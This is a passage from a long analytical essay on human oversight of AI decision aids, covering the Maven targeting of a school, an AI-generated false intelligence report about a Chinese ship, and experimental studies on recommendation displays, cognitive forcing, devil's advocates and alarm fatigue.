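These readings partly explain different things. The old database entry is enough to explain how the school came to be on a target list, and software that let the military attack 1,000 targets in a day may help explain why nobody took it off. AI's share of the blame is small if commanders would have launched the same attack with slower software and the same old records, but larger if slower software would have spread the strikes over a week and left time to update the records. To settle this, investigators would need to publish whether Maven proposed the school, ranked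 it or only displayed it, and how long each reviewer spent on it.

Even if Maven only passed on an old error, it could have made the error harder to notice. A reviewer who checked Maven's suggestion against the DIA's database would have been comparing the database with itself. The match would have been false confirmation, as when a doctor and an AI make the same mistake.

CENTCOM and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information, and CENTCOM has strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. But Maven still can't correct the official databases. If an analyst sees a flag but doesn't get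 the record corrected, the next person to use that record will start with the same error.

The lessons of the strike may themselves be available to few people. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that CENTCOM restricted what investigators had learned from interviews to a handful of officers while other commanders were still ordering strikes. The DIA had not begun the full intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that an independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

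### The Chinese ship

CNN reported in September 2026 that, in another error during the Iran war, US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, traces the report to an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

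Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The ship's actual cargo remains unknown.

The second use of AI probably mattered as much as the first. Officers learn to trust the standard format because an analyst used to have to work to produce it, and that work included some checking. When software can put any claim into that format in seconds, the format is no longer evidence that anyone has checked the claim. If ten officers read the same report and find it convincing, they still have only one source.

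Bad analysts failed to question or explain their sources long before AI, according to Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from (Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*).

Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but CNN's sources don't establish what the analyst checked or why officials took a second look. If a rule required the second look, the safeguard worked, though late, but if it happened only because one uneasy person asked a question, the next false report might not be caught.

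### Does AI targeting reduce harm?

The US military's public case for these systems is mainly about speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI cut work that took hours or days to seconds and helped leaders make the right decisions faster than the enemy. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that he also said a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. Neither point shows that fewer civilians die. Albergotti makes the better argument that a machine can take in far more information than a human reviewer and might notice a school that people overlook. He compares these systems with self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer overall.

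That comparison depends on how many strikes there are. Suppose AI halves the share of mistaken strikes from 2% to 1%, but lets the military carry out 1,000 strikes in the time it used to take for 300. Mistaken strikes would rise from 6 to 10. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries currently use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. By the end of the war's first month, US and Israeli forces had hit 13,000 targets.

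The longest record so far comes from Somalia, where the US introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), found that civilian harm increased afterwards and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. These findings count against the claim that the technology is already saving lives. They are weak evidence that AI caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used Maven is secret and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

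Shabibi also describes a strike in which contrary evidence may never have existed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that military observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from work. The US military rejected his claim.

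If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Nobody seems to have found out who was in it. The detection brought the decision forward, before people had gathered the evidence for it. Better image recognition would not have helped, because the question was what the passengers intended.

A person who approves every AI suggestion also approves every error, so human approval is a safeguard only if the person contributes information or judgement of their own. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI system called Lavender, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Witnesses also warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not amount to real control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

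### Petrov, and the trouble with choosing cases by their outcome

People who want a human in charge often cite Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computer reported a US missile launch, and then four more. Petrov correctly reported a false alarm, which was probably caused by sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new warning system, and other operators had no sign of missiles. The small number was probably his best evidence. If 1% of real attacks and 50% of false alarms would show five missiles, that number would be 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack. The lack of confirmation from ground radar was weaker evidence at first, because missiles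 that far away would still have been below the horizon.

Petrov and the Überlingen captain both overruled a machine because of other evidence. The machine was wrong in Petrov's case and right in the captain's. An observer who knew only that each man had overruled a machine could not have told which decision was good.

Petrov's success proves that a person can stop a machine's error, but it is very weak evidence of how often people would. A single success could occur even if officers in his position made the right call only one time in twenty. His story is also famous because it ended well. An officer who readily dismisses warnings will also dismiss a real one, and Petrov never faced a real attack, so it is unknown whether he would have recognised one.

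The other cases have the opposite slant, since most of them became public because people died. Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend and ignored the collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. The pattern was almost the same as at Überlingen, but a last-second manoeuvre saved the aircraft, so a study of fatal collisions would have left the case out. Nobody has published how often CENTCOM's commanders bypassed an alert about old data and still hit the intended target. In the example of 400 flagged targets, investigators would study the two mistakes without hearing about the other 398 targets.

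People also judge an outcome to have been more foreseeable once they know it happened, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. In 2019 the analyst's note about Minab was one remark about one building among a great many, and the people who reviewed the site afterwards had no reason to search for it. It seems impossible to miss in 2026 because the outcome is known. To judge those reviewers fairly, investigators would have to mix the note with others from the same year, give them all to analysts who don't know about the strike, and count how many analysts single it out.

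## Should an aid recommend an action or show evidence for and against?

The crew of the Vincennes had the airliner's altitude on a screen and still believed it was descending, so how a system presents evidence can matter as much as whether it has the evidence. An aid for the emergency doctor could give only an instruction, such as "give the clot-dissolving drug", or it could recommend the drug and give reasons. It could also describe the situation without naming an action, for example by reporting strain on the right side of the heart, or list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the conclusion to her.

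### Instructions and descriptions

A command display tells the user what to do, while a status display only describes the situation. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two for pilots whose aircraft were collecting ice. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall, and the two stalls require nearly opposite responses. Pilots normally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by pulling back.

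Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, 16 of them with ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that indicated where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended a response. The aid was right 70% of the time.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives the stall rates for both displays combined. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% of the time when the aid was right and 89% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates held on every approach, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall on about 39% of approaches (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), which is worse than having no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without one. Pilots would probably trust a more reliable aid more, so each of its remaining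 errors could be even more likely to cause a stall.

Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. A likely reason comes from *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison's work on naval displays. To check a command, a person first has to reason backwards from the action to the situation, whereas a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" can compare that directly with the shaking in the controls.

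Sarter and Schroeder preferred status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That standard is too strict, since an aid only has to prevent more harm than it causes. Bragg and colleagues allowed that a command may be better when a pilot must react at once, even if it sometimes leads to a wrong action. But the reported results don't compare longer and shorter deadlines, so they can't show how short a deadline must be for a command to be the better choice.

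Part of the problem is that the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* points out that an operator can't use that figure to decide case by case whether to follow the advice. Showing the system's confidence at each moment could help, provided that confidence is lower when the system is wrong.

### The cost of good instructions

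A correct instruction can still do harm. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players from 55 countries play full games, some with help at critical moments. An "action signal" revealed the best move, while an "attention signal" indicated only that the position was critical.

Action signals most improved the move they were given for, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on later moves. Attention signals improved the immediate move less but led to stronger play afterwards. Players did better with either signal than with no help.

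Poulidis and colleagues think that being given the answer reduced the players' effort and interrupted their thinking. The best move may also have led to positions the players would not have chosen and did not understand. Similarly, an emergency doctor who gives a drug because an aid recommended it may not know what to do if the patient's blood pressure keeps falling.

An attention signal alone gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of an action signal, but it gave weaker players less. Poulidis and colleagues recommend action signals when time is very short and the aid is reliable. Their attention signals came from a program that could identify critical positions almost perfectly. A hospital aid would sometimes miss a critical moment, and a doctor who had learned to wait for its signal would then make an error of omission.

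### The US Navy's display

The Navy set up its research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, after two opposite mistakes. The captain of the Vincennes fired on a harmless aircraft. A year earlier, the captain of the USS Stark had not fired on an approaching aircraft because he did not think it was a threat, and it attacked his ship. A display that simply made crews more reluctant to shoot would have helped the Vincennes but harmed the Stark.

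Aircraft are hard to identify because most individual clues are weak. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain that crews generally consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet harmless and one below 10,000 feet a possible threat, while anything in between is difficult to classify. The airliner that the Vincennes shot down was at about 12,000 feet, so its altitude alone was weak evidence. Its climb was much more informative.

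In tests with existing equipment, experienced officers forgot such trends or attached them to the wrong aircraft, and some kept their first assessment regardless of later information. The Navy's prototype therefore plotted each aircraft's altitude and distance over time, so officers did not have to remember earlier readings. An arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

A panel called "basis for assessment" showed the system's current assessment of an aircraft, such as "threat", and listed the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the assumptions needed to accept it. For example, a crew might have to assume that an aircraft was carrying a weapon to treat it as a threat. Seeing that assumption written down could prompt the captain to send a friendly aircraft to look. Officers could also select a different hypothesis and see how well the same data fitted it.

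Some earlier evidence supported this approach. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which Tolcott and Marvin reduced confirmation bias among army intelligence analysts with displays that explicitly showed the uncertainty about enemy positions.

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version with eight expert teams, each led by a captain and a tactical action officer. Each team worked through two simulated peacekeeping scenarios with the prototype and two without it. The scenarios presented many ambiguous aircraft in a short time.

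Teams using the prototype identified more of the critical aircraft early and midway through a scenario, but not late, when the threats may have become obvious anyway. They were more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. The number of aircraft they warned or illuminated with radar, which can provoke an attack, did not change. Team members also spent less time asking one another for basic data.

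These gains are useful, but they don't show that listing contrary evidence helped, because the teams tested the whole prototype at once and looked most often at the panels for quick recognition. In an earlier analysis, officers assessed situations by matching them to a familiar pattern in 87% of their information exchanges and by building an explanation in 12%. Officers did rate the evidence panel as a substantial help when data conflicted and they had time to read it. The reported results don't show whether crews became less likely to fire on a harmless aircraft.

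### Evaluative AI

The computer scientist Tim Miller made a similar proposal for modern AI in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Most systems recommend an answer and then justify it. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", narrows the options to the plausible ones and lets the person choose which to examine. It then gives the evidence for and against that option, and need not recommend anything. The doctor could select "clot" and see a swollen leg listed as evidence for it and a clean ultrasound as evidence against it, then do the same for "heart attack".

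To build such a system, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, gave each piece of evidence a weight:

weight of evidence = log(likelihood ratio)

Taking logarithms lets us add evidence to the odds instead of multiplying. For the doctor who is 80% sure of a clot, the natural logarithm of the odds is 1.39. A clean ultrasound with a likelihood ratio of 1/8 adds −2.08, which gives −0.69, or the same 33% as before. Adding findings this way is correct only if they are independent given the diagnosis. If two findings are signs of the same failing heart, adding both counts the same evidence twice.

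Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence but wasn't told which price it referred to. A third, the evaluative group, saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. The AI was wrong for half of the houses.

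| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with its evidence | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| Evidence for the AI's answer, unnamed | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence for and against every answer | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

The evaluative display greatly reduced overreliance compared with the recommendation and took no longer to use. It also slightly improved the Brier score (0.27 compared with 0.29), which measures how far people's stated probabilities are from the truth, with 0 being perfect.

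Whether the evaluative display improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the recommendation, the display reduced agreement with the AI by about 7 percentage points when the AI was right and by about 21 points when it was wrong. Even if every avoided error became a correct answer, the display would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. If only half of the avoided errors became correct answers, that limit would fall to about 61%. People might respond differently to a more accurate AI, but a test in which the AI is wrong half the time strongly favours any design that makes people follow it less.

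An aid that shows evidence without a recommendation can still pass on the AI's mistakes. In a follow-up study, the evidence for one expensive house pointed towards a medium price, and everyone who saw only the evidence chose medium. The evidence weights came from the same model that would have made the wrong recommendation.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found less favourable results. He gave 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals and asked how likely each individual was to earn more than the median income. In the evaluative group, people had to click to see the evidence.

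| Help | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and with only four judgements per person the scores were noisy. The extra time was statistically significant, but reported workload did not differ. The AI's own score was 0.178, so it could do little to improve the accuracy of people who scored 0.200 without it. Its recommendation was also a probability, such as 70%, which shows some of the uncertainty that a bare answer leaves out.

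About 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence on both sides every time. But when describing how they decided, the group mentioned an average of 1.6 of the 20 facts, compared with 3.1 for people without AI. A list of evidence may therefore replace some of a person's own examination of the case, as a recommendation can.

Accuracy can also hide a difference that matters to the doctor. Two displays might each lead to 30 errors, but one to 20 missed clots and 10 false alarms, and the other to 10 missed clots and 20 false alarms. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) tested for such differences among 290 people who searched texts for a theme with no AI, with one of three kinds of recommendation, or with evidence alone. It measured people's ability to detect the theme separately from their readiness to report it. Performance was similar across these conditions, but readiness to report the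 theme differed.

In emergencies, people may settle on an answer before a recommendation can help. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI information summaries, with and without a recommendation, for time-critical medical events. Participants followed a correct recommendation only 132 of the 203 times they received one. In 51 cases they had picked a wrong answer before the recommendation appeared, and in another 15 they switched to a wrong answer after seeing it. They still ranked both kinds of support as more effective than none.

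### Explanations and the cost of checking

Explanations tend to make people accept an AI's advice more often whether or not it is right, according to earlier research summarised by Le and colleagues. A recommendation with reasons may therefore be less of a compromise between an instruction and a list of evidence than it looks. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that AI advice shifted the doses doctors chose, but adding an explanation made no substantial difference. Doctors' reports of how useful the explanation was did not correlate with its influence on their decisions, so a hospital can't rely on a satisfaction survey to choose between displays.

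Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that such results arise because people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI much easier than solving the maze, but not when reading them took as much work as solving it.

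Suppose the emergency doctor's aid is wrong in one case out of ten, and a check would catch half of those errors. On average, she has to check 20 cases to catch one error. If each check takes two minutes because she has to search the chart, catching one error takes 40 minutes. If the aid marks the suspected clot on the scan and she can judge it in ten seconds, catching one error takes just over three minutes. A list of the factors that most influenced the model, such as age and heart rate, explains its answer but gives her nothing she can quickly verify.

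A deadline leaves less time for checking, so an explanation that works on a quiet shift may go unread in a crisis. Kornowicz suggests that his participants may also have decided that the evidence was not worth their time. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

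Long before evaluative AI, Richards Heuer developed analysis of competing hypotheses at the CIA to help intelligence analysts counter confirmation bias. Analysts list every plausible hypothesis across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side. They then work row by row, marking whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. An item that is consistent with all of them has no diagnostic value. Analysts prefer the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

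The method's weakness is that a count of inconsistencies ignores how strong each one is. Suppose a doctor thinks a clot and a heart attack are equally likely. A clean ultrasound counts against the clot, and two minor findings count against the heart attack, so a simple count favours the clot by two to one. But if the ultrasound result is eight times as likely with a heart attack as with a clot, and each minor finding is only 1.5 times as likely with a clot as with a heart attack, the evidence favours the heart attack by 8 to 2.25, or about 3.6 to 1. Heuer told analysts to consider how diagnostic each item is, but they can fill in the basic table without putting a number on it.

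Controlled tests of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses method have been disappointing. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, found that it reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, compared analysts who had just learned the method with colleagues who had not. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, found that trained analysts did not follow all the steps, and found mixed evidence that the method reduced their confirmation bias.

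Mandel and colleagues had much more success with arithmetic. They adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. People may therefore be better at judging evidence than at combining their judgements, which a computer can do for them.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

When a person has only seconds to act, an instruction is best if the aid is reliable enough in that situation and the response is standard. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems meet both conditions, and the pilot has no time to weigh evidence. The icing experiment shows the risk of giving instructions when the aid is often wrong. In that case, a short description such as "ice on the tail" is safer because the pilot can compare it with what the aircraft is doing.

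With minutes to decide, the emergency doctor has time to read a description of the patient's state, the two or three most likely diagnoses, and the strongest finding against each. In Kornowicz's experiment, reading the evidence added about 15 seconds to a simple judgement, and the doctor would have time for that. If the aid also recommends a diagnosis, a probability and a finding she can check at a glance would be more useful than a long justification. This advice combines results from studies of pilots, naval officers and members of the public, because no experiment has tested such a display on its own with doctors in an emergency.

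Analysts who have hours to reach a judgement can examine a full table of hypotheses and evidence, but the tests of Heuer's method suggest that they should let software do the addition and should combine several people's estimates. They also need to know the source of each item of evidence.

The most useful missing experiment would give experts the same cases with each kind of content under several deadlines, using an aid as accurate as the ones they work with. It should also hold back some of the evidence until later in the case. Le's and Kornowicz's participants could see everything about a case from the start, so it is unknown whether showing evidence for and against would help a doctor who accepted the aid's diagnosis before the clean ultrasound arrived.

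## Do prompts, delays, alarms and training help people correct errors in time?

Evidence on a screen can help the emergency doctor correct a mistake only if she considers it before she acts. Designers have tried to encourage this by making people think before they see the AI's advice, having someone argue against the favoured view, sounding alarms, and training people to expect errors. All of these take time or effort, and a doctor with a few minutes to treat a collapsed patient has little of either to spare.

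### Thinking before seeing the advice

Hospitals have long used checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules that make doctors exclude an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick, intuitive judgement and push the person to reason about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

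In the ordinary designs, people immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation. In the forcing designs, they first had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

| Help | Found the ingredient, all questions | Found it when the AI was wrong | Copied the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% | not applicable |
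| Advice at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Advice with forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the rate of right answers, although people with no AI did even better. Forcing hardly changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, so they seem to have rejected some good advice too. Vasconcelos and colleagues make the same point in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

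If both effects stayed the same size with a better AI, forcing would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79% of the time. That figure is rough because the five-point loss could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that a hospital with a very accurate aid has less to gain from forcing than one with a mediocre aid.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides no evidence that a doctor should wait 30 seconds rather than click a button, which takes about a second. However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage for waiting, and it had no deadline.

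Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't. This was true for choosing the best replacement, but when the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace (21 and 17 percentage points). The difference may therefore be smaller than the paper suggests.

Later tests have had mixed results. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), people read a conversation and a document and wrote a reply. Those who had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's version relied on the AI less, but this requirement did not offset the harm that the AI's invented facts did to the quality of their work. In an experiment with 108 people on decisions about diabetes, questions from the AI encouraged deeper reflection but often reduced performance by adding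 mental effort. Showing the AI's confidence improved performance.

Cognitive forcing has also had disappointing results without AI. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, gave doctors written cases that tend to mislead people. Doctors who used the tool made about as many errors as those who did not, although the doctors interviewed thought it made them more careful.

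One reason may be that forcing makes people think but gives them no new information. Thinking harder about a case also does not guarantee that people will resist bad advice. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that people who saw only an AI's explanation, with no recommendation, overrelied on it more than people given other kinds of help. Yet people who mostly received such explanations learned more about the subject, which suggests that they engaged with it.

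### What answering first costs

Asking for a judgement before showing the advice is the best-tested kind of forcing, and the only one with good figures for how many seconds it adds. *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez, 2023) reports a pilot study in which people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens while a clock counted down a 20-minute shift. Seeing the advice first saved them 13 seconds per patient compared with having no AI. Answering first took them 9 seconds longer but raised their scores. Overreliance was 48% when the advice came first and 14% when people answered first.

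The first two columns below come from the study's averages, and the last two show what those averages would mean for a full shift.

| Help | Seconds per patient | Score per patient | Patients in 20 minutes | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66 | 0.80 | 18 | 14.5 |
| Advice first | 53 | 0.80 | 23 | 18.0 |
| Own answer first | 75 | 0.89 | 16 | 14.2 |

For a single patient, answering before seeing the advice is better if the doctor can spare 22 seconds. When many patients are waiting, seeing the advice first achieves more in total, unless the harm from mistakes outweighs the gain. On these figures, people who see the advice first lose about 4.6 points to mistakes over the shift, compared with 1.8 for people who answer first. Answering first is therefore better once losing a point to a mistake does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as earning a point does good. Giving a clot-dissolving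 drug to the wrong patient could easily do that much harm.

Each pilot had only 15 to 20 usable participants, so these figures are imprecise. The same team also found a benefit under time pressure in a larger experiment in 2024, but Pesapane and colleagues found almost none among radiologists.

### Extra time to reconsider

People who see advice first may treat it as an anchor and stop adjusting their view too soon. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more time would help. The researchers trained 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, then showed them an AI's prediction alongside each student's details. They reversed a correct prediction in 8 of the 36 test cases, choosing cases that people knew enough to judge for themselves. People rejected these false predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds per case and 67% with 25 seconds. The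 time limit made little difference in the other cases.

A second experiment, with 479 people, tested how to divide a fixed amount of time. Some people had about 17.5 seconds for every case. Others had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high, for the same total. Giving more time to the low-confidence cases improved accuracy only when people could also see whether the AI's confidence was low or high. In the low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong, these people were right 43.8% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI. No group saw the AI's confidence without the change in timing, so seeing the confidence level might have produced the gain by itself.

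Even with the label, people did far worse on those cases than people without the AI, who were right 61.8% of the time. Over all cases, both groups scored 61.9%. But the group without AI had 25 seconds for every case, so the AI may have saved time without changing accuracy.

This gives the emergency doctor a reason to spend more time on some decisions than others. An extra 15 seconds on every decision would soon add up, but if the aid is well calibrated, she could take that extra time only when its confidence is low.

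### Having someone disagree

A hospital can also appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group favours, so that its members have to defend their view. The role can be awkward for a junior doctor, and earlier research found that people are more persuasive when they believe what they are arguing. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to a language model instead.

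Their groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction, saw another AI's recommendation and discussed the case before the group decided by majority. The researchers left Black defendants with few earlier crimes out of this AI's training data, so it was right about only 48% of them, compared with 66% of defendants overall.

A devil's advocate that argued against the AI and responded during the discussion significantly improved how appropriately groups relied on its recommendations. The benefit came mainly from familiar kinds of cases, not from those where the AI was least reliable. An advocate that argued against the group's majority had no significant effect. Groups with the most effective version also rated their own performance and teamwork lowest.

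*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader kind of help with 138 groups of three, who had to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member knew two more that the others didn't. No member could identify the best candidate alone, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. A nurse who has seen the swollen leg and a colleague who has seen the clean ultrasound are in a similar position if neither has told the other.

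The language model was not given the facts or the right answer. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an early consensus. After each new message, it scored how useful each of these would be, and it stepped in only if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the model and 56.5% of groups with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member.

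Part of this large gain may reflect more agreement rather than better individual judgement, because groups with the model were much more likely to be unanimous, and a group with two members right and one wrong counted as a failure. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the devil's advocate, because the same groups received summaries and prompts. The groups talked for at least five minutes and had no deadline, so a team treating a collapsed patient could not use the method unchanged.

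This kind of help might be most useful to junior staff who see a problem but hesitate to speak up. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said that an AI devil's advocate had made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another thought the AI was not worth the effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway. But when a different system passed on junior members' objections anonymously in its own words, it often made them feel less safe and less satisfied.

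Unlike an objection prompted by the evidence, an assigned objection is not in itself a sign of error. Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a patient has a clot, and a colleague who objects to 60% of wrong diagnoses and 10% of right ones objects to hers. Her confidence should fall to 40%, because the colleague is six times as likely to object if the diagnosis is wrong. If the objection comes instead from a devil's advocate that objects to every diagnosis, that fact alone should leave her at 80%.

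The advocate can still help by pointing out something specific she has overlooked, such as the clean ultrasound. She should then revise her view because of the ultrasound, not because anyone objected. If the advocate offers only general doubts, she will spend time answering them and learn nothing about the patient. An aid that objects only when it finds evidence against the diagnosis would interrupt her less often and give her more information each time.

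### Giving different people different help

Forcing everyone to think longer wastes the time of people who already check the advice. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, tried to identify those who don't. They used probe questions, in which the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong, to see whether people followed it. Two probes, reached after about six minutes, were enough to place 92% of people correctly in the half that overrelied more or the half that overrelied less. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers based the true split on all questions in the first half of the session, including the probes.

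In the main test, 526 people treated aliens with timers on the screen. After two probes, one group received help matched to their behaviour. People who overrelied on the AI saw its recommendation immediately when the AI was certain and got no help when it was uncertain. Those who overrelied less usually saw the recommendation immediately.

The matched help worked for people who overrelied on the AI. They scored 0.03 points above the AI's accuracy, whereas similar people who always saw the recommendation first scored 0.03 below it and took about as long. People who did not overrely gained no significant accuracy from the matched help and took 51 seconds per question instead of 44. Across all participants, accuracy did not improve significantly.

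Those results come from an AI that Swaroop and colleagues treated as uncertain exactly when its recommendation was wrong, so the matched help hid every wrong recommendation from the people most likely to follow it. A real aid is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high, and hiding its low-confidence advice would also hide some correct advice.

Probes are also hard to use with real patients, since a hospital can't show a doctor wrong advice about someone she is treating. It could use simulated cases, as airports do when they test baggage screeners with planted items. But a person's tendency to rely too much on advice may change with the task and the day, so a probe in a quiet training room might not reveal how a doctor behaves on a crowded night shift.

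A simpler approach is to adapt to how much the person trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a forced pause improved both reliance and accuracy when people's trust was high. When trust was low, showing a message for 10 seconds that the AI was "thinking" improved neither. Slowing people down seems to help those who would otherwise accept advice too quickly, but it does not make sceptical people value good advice more.

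### Why people ignore alarms

An alarm takes no one's time until it sounds, and it can draw attention to a patient whom nobody is watching. But most alarms for a rare problem will be false even if the system is fairly accurate. Suppose an aid monitors 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a clot. If it detects 90% of the clots and wrongly sounds for 10% of the other patients, it will give 18 true alarms and 98 false ones.

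| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clot | 18 | 2 |
| No clot | 98 | 882 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are true, or about 16%. An alarm is nine times as likely for a patient with a clot as for one without, which makes it fairly strong evidence, but the odds of a clot before the alarm are only 1 to 49. Even if the aid found all 20 clots, only 17% of its alarms would be true. To make half the alarms true at the original detection rate, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to under 2%.

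Ignoring such an alarm can therefore be reasonable. Checking all 116 at five minutes each would take nearly ten hours, or 32 minutes for each clot found. If a doctor leaves a resuscitation to check an alarm for another patient, there is about a five-in-six chance that the second patient has no clot. She may also have already examined that patient and considered everything that set off the alarm.

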